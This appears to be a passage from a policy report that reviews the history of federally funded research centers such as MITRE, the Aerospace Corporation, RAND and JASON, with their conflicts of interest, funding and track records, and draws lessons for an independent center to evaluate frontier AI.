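GAO's audits in 2008, 2019, 2022 and 2024 examined the centers' contracts, conflicts of interest and oversight. None set out to score the accuracy of the centers' advice. The sponsors GAO interviewed mostly measured satisfaction, which does not establish accuracy either.

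Some reviews come closer to judging quality. Several Energy Department laboratories have outside scientists check whether their research is sound. The Defense Business Board proposed that every seven to ten years independent experts review each defense center in depth, including the quality of its work. A 2005 White House assessment, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, gave four National Science Foundation centers the top rating of "Effective", but the rating was for running facilities such as telescopes and supercomputers.

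The Pentagon also had not consistently collected information on its pilot program for sensitive data or planned how to evaluate it, HSToday reported. The program let defense centers use contractors' information without first asking permission from what could be hundreds of companies. Six centers enrolled 33 projects, but researchers dropped 11 after finding that they did not need the data. Centers that completed projects told GAO that the access had made their analyses more robust.

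Tracking recommendations would show whether agencies used the advice, but not whether the advice was good. Some advice cannot be checked afterward. If the Pentagon cancels a weapon because a center predicts it will fail, nobody learns whether it would have worked.

Cost estimates, schedules and forecasts of technical performance are easier to check because reviewers can later compare them with the results. The Pentagon hired RAND to investigate why its weapons programs cost more than expected, and RAND found that officials needed to re-examine the assumptions behind their estimates. The reviews of RAND that GAO described in 2019 did not test RAND's own predictions in a similar way.

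## Case histories of engineering advice: Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation

Lincoln Laboratory, MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation, or the teams they grew out of, helped build complicated systems as well as reviewing other people's work. The performance of those systems, such as whether a missile failed on the launch pad, is better evidence of the quality of their advice than a client survey.

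In the 1950s the Air Force wanted a computerized air defense network and a missile that could reach the Soviet Union. It had few officers trained to design either or to supervise the companies that would. It turned to a university laboratory for air defense and a private company for missiles. In each case, a new nonprofit corporation later took over much of the work.

### SAGE and the founding of MITRE

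The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) collected radar data at large direction centers, where digital computers helped operators track aircraft and guide interceptors toward hostile ones. Each center had two computers, one on standby. Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*, a history that the Air Force published, notes that other computers of the time failed every few hours, while SAGE's had to keep running for years.

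MIT's engineers could attempt this because they had already built Whirlwind, a computer the Navy had funded as a simulator for training pilots. According to Volmar's Harvard dissertation, *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (2019), the project received an unfavorable review in 1949, and the Air Force then became its patron. Critics complained that the team had spent about $5 million in five years on a machine that almost nobody else could see a use for. If the Navy had waited for a clear need before funding Whirlwind, the Air Force might have had no experienced team to hire.

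Programmers were even scarcer. RAND took on much of SAGE's programming as a favor to the Air Force, because no commercial firm wanted it. The division that did this work soon outgrew the rest of RAND and in 1957 became the nonprofit System Development Corporation. At one point it employed about 90 percent of the country's computer programmers, according to *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), a study by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment.

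By 1956 Lincoln had essentially finished its research on SAGE, but the system still had to work with offshore radars, early warning aircraft, new interceptors and ground-to-air missiles. Each could require changes to the software or hardware. The Army also did not want an Air Force computer controlling its Nike missiles. Someone had to do the systems engineering to make the parts work together.

MIT's leaders did not want Lincoln to take the job. Johnson writes that they feared the work would pull the university away from research and lead companies to see MIT as a competitor and cut their grants and donations. The Air Force formally offered Lincoln the job in May 1956, and Lincoln declined in September.

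Air Force officers found Lincoln Laboratory hard to manage. One colonel complained that Lincoln said it wanted to leave the program but obstructed Air Force engineers who tried to take over parts of it. A general suggested threatening to take away the laboratory's prototype computer. Lincoln could resist its sponsor because the Air Force had nobody equally good to replace it.

The Air Force then invited 13 contractors to submit proposals. Only RCA did, and Air Force headquarters rejected its proposal, probably because a for-profit adviser was already causing trouble in the missile program. A "hardware ban" discouraged other companies from bidding. It barred the systems engineer from making the equipment, because the systems engineer would learn too much about the Air Force's plans to compete fairly for production contracts. The System Development Corporation wanted the job, but experts from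 Lincoln and the Air Force thought it saw systems engineering as little more than programming and operations analysis.

Robert Everett, who headed the Lincoln division that worked on SAGE's computer, argued that Lincoln should keep doing the systems engineering. He thought researchers would lose influence over the system if they stopped engineering it, and that systems engineering would stagnate without research close by. His second point is also an argument against an AI center that only reads developers' test reports.

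In January 1958 the secretary of the Air Force and MIT's acting president reached a compromise. Everett's division would leave Lincoln to form the core of MITRE, a new nonprofit that could work only for the government, and Lincoln would go back to research. The arrangement kept an experienced team together, and MITRE's first offices were in buildings at Lincoln. MITRE came into being on July 1, 1958, the day the first SAGE direction center became operational, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers*.

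By then SAGE was already shrinking. In December 1955 the Air Force had planned 46 direction centers at a cost of $1.16 billion. Volmar reports that it built 22 and that the project cost an estimated $11 billion, though the two cost figures may not cover the same things. SAGE had been designed to stop bombers, but the Soviet Union had invested in missiles instead of a large bomber fleet, and a missile could easily destroy SAGE's centers. The Air Force planned stronger centers hundreds of feet underground but suspended the plan in late 1959. By the time the last center opened in 1963, five others had closed, each after four years or less of operation.

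SAGE never faced a real attack, so nobody knows how well it would have worked against bombers. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Volmar quotes, wrote that an enemy could have jammed it easily and that its tests "were fudged" to hide flaws. Its defenders say it trained thousands of programmers and engineers, helped create the computer industry and led to automated air traffic control, which were real benefits but not the reason the Air Force bought it.

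Much of the favorable history comes from the people who built the system. Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith began their standard account in 1967 under contract to MITRE. MITRE printed it in 1975 with a foreword by Everett, who was by then its president. Redmond had earlier helped write a secret Air Force history that documented many embarrassing management failures, but Volmar says the Air Force's side of the story almost disappeared from the published version.

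Lincoln's engineers knew better than almost anyone how to build an air defense system, but that did not make them the best judges of whether the country still needed one. The need depended on what the Soviet Union would build, and the engineers had staked their careers on the project.

### Ramo-Wooldridge and the hardware ban

The missile program is the closest precedent for advice on frontier AI, because the Air Force bought expertise from a company that could profit from what it learned. In February 1954 a committee led by the mathematician John von Neumann reported that an intercontinental missile could be ready in six to eight years if a new, unusually capable technical group directed the work. The committee thought the government might have to draft people from universities, industry and its own agencies.

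The Air Force hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, a new company, to assemble the group. According to a history attached to a report by the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee (1960), it did so because aircraft manufacturers had other work and would struggle to attract top scientists. Ramo-Wooldridge could attract them, and the Air Force expected it to be objective because it did not make missiles. Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, said the company should either be a small advisory staff or take full responsibility for systems engineering, with as many people as that required, and the Air Force chose the larger role.

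Ramo-Wooldridge directed the technical work of the companies building the missiles and could see both their confidential data and the government's plans. To limit the conflict of interest, the Air Force barred it from developing or producing the missiles or any of their components. Its staff gave technical advice but did not sit on the committees that evaluated bids, according to Air Force / Space Digest (1964).

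The arrangement produced missiles quickly. The Air Force sent Thor, a medium-range missile, to Britain in September 1958 and declared the first intercontinental missile, Atlas, operational a year later. The 1960 committee concluded that the arrangement had "worked extremely well" in both quality and speed.

Even so, the program was expensive, and some of its mistakes were avoidable. GAO's *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960) put the Air Force's commitments at about $7 billion by May 1960. Both the Air Force and Ramo-Wooldridge had stressed the importance of firing an assembled missile on a ground stand before trying to fly one. But the Thor test stands were ten months late, partly because of a dispute over who would pay for them, while the Air Force moved the flights forward. It tried to fly Thor more than a year before the first ground test of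 a complete missile. The Army tested every Jupiter missile on the ground first and had better results in flight.

GAO also found that the Air Force had not clearly divided responsibility for Thor's ground tests between the manufacturer and Ramo-Wooldridge. It blamed Air Force management more than the adviser. The Air Force had withheld many internal records from the auditors, so their account of who decided what is incomplete.

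Rival companies had complained about Ramo-Wooldridge's inside position from the beginning. The firm put its missile advisers in a separate unit, later called Space Technology Laboratories (STL), and moved its headquarters to another site. According to Johnson, these steps did not satisfy competitors, who withheld as much information from the company as they could. The conflict of interest could make the advice worse even if the advisers were fair, because they had less information.

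The hardware ban also had gaps. It did not apply to Thompson Products, the automotive and aircraft supplier that had financed Ramo-Wooldridge. It also left Ramo-Wooldridge free to make other products, such as computers and semiconductors, and its founders believed the company had to manufacture to grow. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the company got permission to build hardware for testing missile nose cones. Competitors saw the ban disappearing as STL went on to build two lunar probes, the first of which was lost in August 1958 when its rocket exploded.

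The new product lines needed cash, which Thompson provided in return for stock. In 1958 the two companies merged to form TRW, and STL, the Air Force's missile adviser, became a wholly owned subsidiary of a manufacturer. The Air Force had faced similar problems when RAND was part of Douglas Aircraft, and again in 1957, when it hired a unit of an electronics manufacturer to evaluate new weapons.

Committees in both houses of Congress investigated between 1957 and 1959. In September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended turning Space Technology Laboratories (STL) into a nonprofit like RAND. The Air Force's own committee reached a similar conclusion a few months later. It wrote that the Air Force still needed outside experts to plan missile systems, judge proposals and monitor progress, but that these experts must not compete with industry, even for experimental hardware. It also worried that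 STL's growth could restrict the flow of technical ideas.

The committee included James McCormack, the retired general who had negotiated MITRE's creation on MIT's behalf, and executives from Hughes Aircraft and Bendix, whose industry stood to gain if STL shrank. But the committee also recommended keeping a privileged adviser, which those companies might have preferred to do without.

### The Aerospace Corporation

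TRW did not want to give up STL, so the Air Force asked a group of private citizens to organize a new body, the Aerospace Corporation, which they founded in California on June 3, 1960. Within a week it had a $1 million contract and a $5 million advance, so it did not have to ask charitable foundations for capital. Aerospace had 15 employees at the end of its first month and more than 1,700 after six months. By the end of 1962 it had 4,275, including 1,463 engineers and scientists.

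Three quarters of Aerospace's staff came from Space Technology Laboratories (STL), according to the Office of Technology Assessment. That figure probably comes from the corporation's own records or histories, and it doesn't measure how much knowledge the staff brought with them. Aerospace also bought its first buildings from STL and paid it as a subcontractor to continue some of the work until Aerospace's own staff could take over. Aerospace could hardly have started so quickly without STL, the company it was replacing.

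Some members of the 1960 committee had worried about this move, warning that key STL employees might hesitate to make a career in an organization that could never compete for business, and that forcing them to choose too quickly could damage urgent projects. The report's attached notes, which not every member endorsed, suggested considering STL's pay scales, giving employees pension credit for past service, and offering executives bonuses or deferred pay. An AI center that recruited from developers would have to make similar offers, but it would be competing with salaries and shares that could be worth far more.

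Aerospace also needed a way to work with manufacturers that had contracts only with the government. Jensen's *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer* (about 1964) describes how the Air Force inserted "enabling clauses" into those contracts, which required the manufacturers to attend meetings with Aerospace, answer its requests for technical information and accept its technical direction. If a direction changed a contract, the Air Force and Aerospace issued it together as a numbered directive, because only a government official could commit public money.

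Aerospace promised to treat a manufacturer's secrets as carefully as a prudent company would treat its own, but warned that it would give them to the government if required. A company that was still uneasy could negotiate a separate agreement for specific data. Employees in sensitive positions had to report their outside interests periodically. Jensen, Aerospace's general counsel, wrote that industry and government seemed to have received these policies well, but that is the corporation's own judgment.

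The enabling clauses gave Aerospace a way to make companies share information, which the federal rules for FFRDCs do not provide. The clauses worked because missile makers depended on the Air Force's business. The government could write similar clauses into its own contracts for AI models, but a developer with many other customers could refuse to sign.

Making the adviser a nonprofit did not end the complaints. On June 2, 1960, the day before Aerospace was founded, the *Congressional Record* carried criticism that federal research centers were nationalized companies that competed with private business while receiving subsidies and paying no tax. The new arrangement also made the adviser more dependent on its sponsor. STL had a parent company with other customers, while Aerospace relied on the Air Force for its first contract, its starting capital and its access to manufacturers. According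 to the notes attached to the 1960 report, only the Air Force could limit a nonprofit's growth, through the work it assigned.

### Collision avoidance: from prototype to product

In 1959 MITRE also began working for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on air traffic control, which used much of the same technology as air defense. MITRE and Lincoln later helped the FAA develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates from their replies whether a collision is likely and, if so, gives the pilots an instruction to climb or descend.

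In developing the collision avoidance system TCAS, Lincoln worked mainly on detecting and tracking other aircraft, and MITRE worked on the logic that chooses the maneuver. They tested the design in simulations and in flight. RTCA, a standards body of government and industry members, then published a performance standard based on the results, and companies such as Honeywell and Collins built and sold equipment to meet it. In 1987, a year after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people, Congress required TCAS on larger airliners.

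The standard later needed correction. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb, but a controller had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. A later version of the standard improved how the system reverses its instructions when one aircraft does not comply.

Lincoln and MITRE could build and test the TCAS design without competing with the manufacturers that sold it. The same division of labor might suit tests or safeguards for AI models. But the law required airlines to install TCAS, and a center that published a good AI standard could not make developers adopt it.

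### The list of software vulnerabilities

Since 1999 MITRE has maintained Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known software flaw its own number. Companies and security teams around the world use the numbers to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. The Department of Homeland Security has provided most of the funding, in recent years through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

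On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the program's board that its contract to run the list would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. Some board members announced a new nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to reduce the program's reliance on a single government sponsor.

The scare was about money, not an unwelcome finding, and the list kept running. But a service that much of the world's software industry relied on had come within a day of losing its funding because one agency had not yet renewed a contract. The federal rule on "reasonable continuity" does not cover the needs of the list's other users.

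## Case histories of policy analysis: RAND

RAND mostly produces written studies, which are harder to judge than a radar network or a missile. Still, some of RAND's studies led to large decisions, and historians have argued over them ever since.

### Leaving Douglas Aircraft

RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND, a research program that the Army Air Forces paid for at Douglas Aircraft, a large manufacturer of military airplanes in Santa Monica, California. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after World War II, and Douglas could hire them more easily than the government.

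Project RAND began inside Douglas Aircraft, which put some of the Air Force's long-range planners in a company that hoped to build the weapons they were comparing. *The RAND Corporation* (Smith 1966), a history of its early years, describes the suspicion this caused among rival manufacturers. Douglas executives, for their part, thought the project was losing them contracts because Air Force officers did not want to seem to favor the company. Many of the researchers had come from universities and disliked working for an aircraft maker.

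In 1948 Project RAND left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit, with the Air Force's agreement and financial help from the Ford Foundation. The conflict of interest was a main reason for the split, which both Douglas and its competitors wanted. Even without proof, the suspicion that Douglas had biased a study was enough to make the project a burden. The split made RAND independent of a company that sold aircraft to the Air Force, but the Air Force remained its dominant client. Six years later, the Air Force again relied on a for-profit contractor for technical advice, this time Ramo-Wooldridge.

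### The bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to choose sites for new bomber bases overseas. Its B-47 jet bombers could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refueling, so the Air Force planned to move them to foreign bases when a war began, a plan it had not asked RAND to evaluate.

Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who worked with RAND's economists, broadened the question. He and three colleagues compared four ways of running the bomber force:

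- Operate in wartime from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union.
- Operate from overseas bases farther away.
- Fly from the United States and land overseas only to refuel.
- Fly from the United States and refuel in the air from tanker aircraft.

For each basing plan, the RAND team estimated the cost of destroying a given set of targets. They considered the distances from the American bases to the targets, to supplies and to Soviet airfields. A base near the targets shortened the bombers' flights but put them within easy reach of a Soviet attack. The team estimated that a surprise attack with a modest number of atomic bombs could destroy most of the bombers at such bases before they took off. Refueling in the air avoided this danger but required an expensive fleet of tankers.

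The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and landing them overseas only to refuel. This would do the same damage for less money, and a refueling stop with few aircraft would be a poor target. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, came out in April 1954. By then Wohlstetter's team had given dozens of briefings, many to skeptical officers, and the Air Force's leaders had accepted the central recommendation. Admirers credit the study with saving about $1 billion in construction.

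The study's influence is disputed. In *The Wizards of Armageddon*, a history of nuclear strategists, Kaplan (1983) writes that the Strategic Air Command was already moving toward flying from the United States for its own reasons. The command also came to depend on tankers more than RAND had advised. American intelligence in the mid-1950s overestimated the Soviet bomber force, so the danger was probably less immediate than it seemed. In 1956 Wohlstetter's group recommended bomb-resistant shelters for the bombers, but the Air Force did not build them. Following the first study's advice was expected to save the Air Force money, whereas shelters would have competed with new aircraft for funds.

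RAND rejected its sponsor's plan but did not question the sponsor's belief in bombers. It also had time to reframe the problem and argue its case for more than a year. Jason Matheny, RAND's president since 2022, said in ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that early RAND had about 500 employees and hundreds of projects at a time. An organization of that size, with a steady contract, could let a few people spend years on a question somewhat different from the one the client had asked.

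### Fire stations in New York

In 1968 RAND began working for New York City, whose mayor, John Lindsay, wanted to apply the Pentagon's analytical methods to city services. The next year the city and RAND set up the New York City-RAND Institute. Fire alarms had risen steeply during the 1960s, and the institute's researchers studied how many fire companies the city needed and where to put them.

They judged a plan largely by how quickly firefighters could arrive. One of their main tools was a "square-root law" for the average distance from a fire to the nearest available company:

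D ≈ k√(A/n)

Here A is the area of a district, n is the number of available companies, and k is a constant that depends on the street pattern and the placement of stations. Each company covers an area of about A/n, and the distance across an area grows with its square root. If a district has ten available companies and loses one, the average distance rises by a factor of √(10/9), or about 5 percent. Closing a station therefore appears to add little travel distance wherever stations are already close together.

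The researchers had firefighters time real runs with stopwatches, then used the results to convert distances into travel times. Another model let planners calculate how removing or moving a station would change travel times and workloads.

In November 1972 the city used this work to close six fire companies and move seven others. More closures followed, especially during the fiscal crisis of 1975. Over the same decade, fire and abandonment destroyed much of the South Bronx. *The Fires* (Flood, 2010) reports that seven Bronx census tracts lost more than 97 percent of their buildings.

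In *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), Deborah and Rodrick Wallace blame the closures for much of the destruction. They argue that weaker fire service let small fires grow and drive families out of damaged buildings, and that fires then increased in the nearby neighborhoods where those families crowded. They also object that travel time is a poor proxy for fire damage, and that the models understated how busy companies in the worst areas were. An average can hide the nights when several buildings burn at once and the nearest available company is far away. Flood adds that officials distorted the results by protecting stations in politically influential neighborhoods.

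The researchers' defenders can point out that fires had been rising for years before 1972. Landlords were also abandoning buildings, and some hired arsonists. *Born in Flames* (Ansfield, 2025) puts much of the blame on owners who burned their property to collect insurance. The city was short of money and would probably have closed fire companies in 1975 even without a model. Other cities adopted the institute's methods, and a paper on moving fire companies during large fires won the Lanchester Prize, a leading award in operations research. The prize was for the mathematics, though, and doesn't show that the closures were safe.

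The closures probably made the fires worse, but their effect is hard to separate from that of arson and abandonment. RAND had no stake in which stations closed, but its client wanted to save money, and the people who lived near the stations had little say in what the models measured. The institute closed in 1975.

### Vietnam and the Pentagon Papers

In 1964 the Pentagon had RAND interview prisoners and defectors from the Viet Cong, the communist forces in South Vietnam. According to RAND's own published history, *RAND in Southeast Asia* (Elliott 2010), the first researchers on the project described the fighters as committed and hard to defeat. Leon Gouré, who took over the work, reported that American bombing was damaging their morale. The Air Force liked this conclusion, and senior officials welcomed Gouré's briefings. Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, read the interviews and concluded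 that the enemy would not give up. RAND tolerated both views, but officials in Washington listened more to the optimistic one while it could still affect policy.

By 1969 some of the staff had turned openly against the war. In October six analysts, including Kellen and Daniel Ellsberg, published a letter calling for the United States to withdraw. RAND disliked the publicity but did not stop them. RAND held a set of a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam in its safes, and that month Ellsberg began secretly copying it. He gave the history, now called the Pentagon Papers, to *The New York Times*, which began publishing it in June 1971.

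In response to a security breach, not an unwelcome study, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird ordered the Air Force to take control of the classified documents at RAND. RAND's president, Henry Rowen, soon left, but RAND kept its Air Force contract. Still, the episode showed how quickly a sponsor could restrict the secret information RAND's work depended on. A developer deciding whether to give an outside center its model weights might draw a different lesson, because one trusted employee, with some help from a former colleague, was able to copy thousands of secret pages.

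### The 2023 executive order on AI

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and the results of safety tests. That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order while taking large gifts from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker treats possible catastrophe from advanced AI as one of its main concerns. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

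Politico had already reported on Open Philanthropy's influence that October. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary of the story in Fortune, the organization was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics saw a network steering Washington toward one view of AI.

Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the charge in a letter to Matheny in September 2024. He cited Politico's report that a senior RAND scientist and others had given the White House "substantial" drafts, particularly for Section 4 of the order. He wrote that the order also included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress the month before. He put Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts to RAND at $16 million and accused RAND of having close ties to companies that would benefit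 from the order. He asked RAND to explain its role and to identify staff paid by other organizations.

Some of Cruz's claims were wrong or out of date. His letter called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it was not. Cruz also described Matheny as a current member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help hold its directors to the company's public mission, but Matheny had left in December 2023. Cruz wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing or considering an AI model, but the order's initial reporting threshold was higher than the computing power used for any model known at the time.

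Matheny acknowledged shortly before Biden signed the order that RAND had assisted the White House, and a RAND spokesperson described the assistance as initial recommendations for some provisions. In September 2025, a spokesperson told Fox News (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*) that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had provided expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. The spokesperson also said that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached the subject.

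These accounts differ mainly over how much RAND contributed. It is normal for a policy research center to answer officials' questions, and sending them draft language is not improper in itself. The overlap between RAND's testimony and the order suggests that RAND's ideas had influence, though other groups were proposing similar rules. Neither Cruz's letter nor RAND's replies contain evidence that Open Philanthropy dictated a provision.

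But a donor can have influence without giving instructions, by choosing whom to fund. Open Philanthropy had supported Matheny's work before. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), it gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Georgetown University center that Matheny founded. The article also notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. If that happened here, Open Philanthropy gave people who already shared its concerns more money, staff and time than they would otherwise have had. Some of them then advised the White House.

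### Who pays for the AI work

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend much of the money it gave RAND. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a $10.5 million gift on those terms in October 2023, the month of the executive order. Open Philanthropy explained a smaller gift in 2024 by saying that Matheny's past work on technology and security had impressed it. Giving him this discretion kept the donor out of individual projects, but it also made the choice of RAND's president more important.

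The gifts continued after the dispute. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* describe the two most recent gifts below. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, paid for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Fellowships and research on emerging technology |
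| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China research center and a research fund |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

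These six gifts come to $37 million. The true total is probably higher, because Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a database entry on RAND's funders, lists another $10 million from Good Ventures for 2023.

Private gifts have become much more important to RAND as a whole. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*, a 2020 article, reports that RAND had not relied on them for a major part of its revenue before it began a $400 million fundraising campaign that year. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists $59.2 million in contributions for fiscal 2025, out of $469.7 million in revenue. That was more than either the Air Force or the Army provided. Grants and contracts from foundations added $32.2 million. Federal agencies still supplied about 71 percent of revenue, and private companies less than 1 percent.

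RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, which count promised gifts differently, show contributions rising from $32.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025. One donor, whom RAND did not name, accounted for about 68 percent of the promised money still to come. RAND's list of funders names Coefficient Giving as the adviser on a gift from the National Philanthropic Trust. Several other donors on the list are also funds that pass on money from people whom RAND doesn't identify.

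RAND has long argued that its procedures protect its work from funders. *Research Integrity* says that RAND screens projects for conflicts, requires disclosure, and names the source of funding in published research. In a notice attached to *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation*, RAND adds that its findings rest on evidence and do not necessarily reflect donors' preferences. These rules may well keep a donor from changing a conclusion, but they do less to keep donors from influencing which subjects RAND studies. RAND acknowledges that its research questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Neither its integrity page nor its funding page mentions a limit on how much one donor may give.

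Philanthropic money can pay for AI research on questions that no agency has asked yet, and it makes RAND less dependent on the government. But an adviser with no products to sell can still depend on a funder that has a position on the issue. The Pentagon's conflict-of-interest rules for its federally funded centers are better suited to financial interests than to opinions, so they might cover a donor's large stake in an AI developer but would not cover a donor's strong views on AI risk.

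The Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and in 2025 moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to a charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Moskovitz no longer stands to gain personally from those shares, but the charity would have more to give away if Anthropic's value rose. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that money for independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the valuations of AI companies. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI completed their planned stock market listings.

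## Case histories of short scientific studies: JASON

RAND's study of bomber bases took about three years, but JASON's professors usually have six weeks before they go back to their universities. That leaves them little time to learn a new subject or run experiments. Few of them need the money, so a sponsor has little leverage over them.

### How a study works

JASON grew out of a plan by physicists to make more money from consulting for the Pentagon. In the late 1950s, they did this work over the summer through defense contractors, which earned twice as much from it as the physicists did. According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), several of the physicists decided to form their own company, Theoretical Physics Incorporated. Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his part in inventing the laser, persuaded them to work through the nonprofit Institute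 for Defense Analyses instead.

A steering committee decides who may join JASON, according to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in an archival directory. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, writes that members can stay as long as they like unless the leadership asks them to leave. The incoming chair that year had served for 14 years, less than the median. With such long service, members may remember what an agency tried 20 years earlier, but it can also slow the arrival of new fields. JASON began adding people from outside physics in the 1970s, after some acrimony, and when biologists joined in the 1990s, they had to teach the physicists how to sequence DNA.

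In 2019, Science magazine reported that JASON had about 65 members. A May 2026 Pentagon notice, copied in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, gives the number as about 70. Not all members come every summer.

Sponsors bring JASON their questions in the spring. In the early years members listened to secret briefings and then chose what to study. By 2011 JASON's leaders were negotiating each question with the agency that wanted the answer. Finkbeiner reports that a question had to be specific, answerable and useful. JASON told sponsors that it did not advise on policy and could not do useful social science. It had more requests than it could accept, so it could turn down a bad question more easily than a center that depends on one department.

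JASON teams work for up to six weeks in the summer in La Jolla, California, in a building on the campus of General Atomics, a defense contractor. Most of the work requires security clearances. The members hear briefings, read the sponsor's documents, do their own calculations and argue. Colleagues then criticize the draft, and the sponsor receives the report by about October.

For a 2023 study, the National Science Foundation asked JASON six questions about how to identify research that might need protection from foreign governments. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (Kemp, Prince and colleagues, 2024) advised the foundation to judge individual projects rather than declare whole fields sensitive. For example, an extremely accurate clock that exists only as a concept may need no protection, while a less accurate one that fits in a liter and has worked in space could be useful in military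 satellites. JASON avoids policy, but it came quite close when it also warned that formal controls would make research more expensive and drive some people out of it.

The sponsor of a JASON study pays for the report, owns it, and decides who may see it. Section 222 of the defense act for fiscal 2020, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), required the Pentagon to seek an arrangement under which other agencies could order studies if they paid the full cost and a share of the overhead.

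In 2019 JASON cost about $7 million a year, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from POGO, a group that monitors government waste. Science counted 13 studies that year, an average of a little over $500,000 each. It also reported that members earned $1,200 a day, so 30 days of work would have paid $36,000. Finkbeiner wrote in 2011 that members could earn ten times as much by consulting for industry.

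MITRE handles JASON's travel, security and paperwork. It was the only bidder for the contract that began in 2021, according to HigherGov's *Indefinite Delivery Contract HQ003421D0010*. That contract was due to end on August 27, 2026, and in May the Pentagon asked which FFRDCs and university affiliated research centers might want the job next.

### Conflicts of interest

Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) described all the members as tenured professors. By 2019 some worked in private industry, according to WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*. Professors can also consult for companies. JASON itself sells nothing, but an individual member could still have a stake in a study's conclusions.

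Public documents only partly describe the conflict-of-interest rules for JASON's members. MITRE requires all its investigators to follow its conflict-of-interest policy, regardless of sponsor, but does not specify whether JASON's members count as investigators. The Pentagon's rules for defense FFRDCs cover consultants who could influence a center's findings, but JASON is not an FFRDC. The 2026 notice asked for "conflict-free" management, and Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) lists strict compliance with conflict-of-interest requirements among the contractor's duties. Both concern the organization that would run the program. Members' contracts or JASON's own charter may well require disclosures, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

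The rules for the Pentagon's formal advisory boards are much clearer. The DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *An Ethics Guide for Special Government Employees, Including Consultants and Experts* (2024) acknowledges that many outside experts keep ties to the defense industry and sets out the conflict-of-interest laws they must obey. Under the Department of Defense's *Cautionary Guidance and Disqualification* (2025), an adviser who is still a company's director or employee may not take part in matters affecting that company or the class of companies it belongs to. An employee of one AI developer would therefore presumably have to stay out of decisions about AI developers in general.

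In a 2013 notice copied by SAM Daily (2013), the Pentagon described JASON's members as private sector individuals whom a MITRE-run program brings together for short periods, so the rules for government advisers probably do not apply to them automatically. If JASON were to review frontier models, its sponsor could write a similar recusal rule into the contract.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 probably does not cover JASON either. The act requires committees that agencies set up or use for advice to have balanced membership. They must also hold public meetings and release their papers, with exceptions for secrets and some other matters. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), a federal appeals court decided that the act did not cover an expert panel that a contractor had assembled for the Food and Drug Administration. JASON also works through a contractor, and the government has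 little control over how JASON runs. The Department of Defense's *JASON facilities requirements* (2021) states that the government does not control JASON's charter and that moving the summer study would take a vote of the members. Section 222 calls JASON an "independent, private scientific advisory group" but does not mention the 1972 act, so the question remains open.

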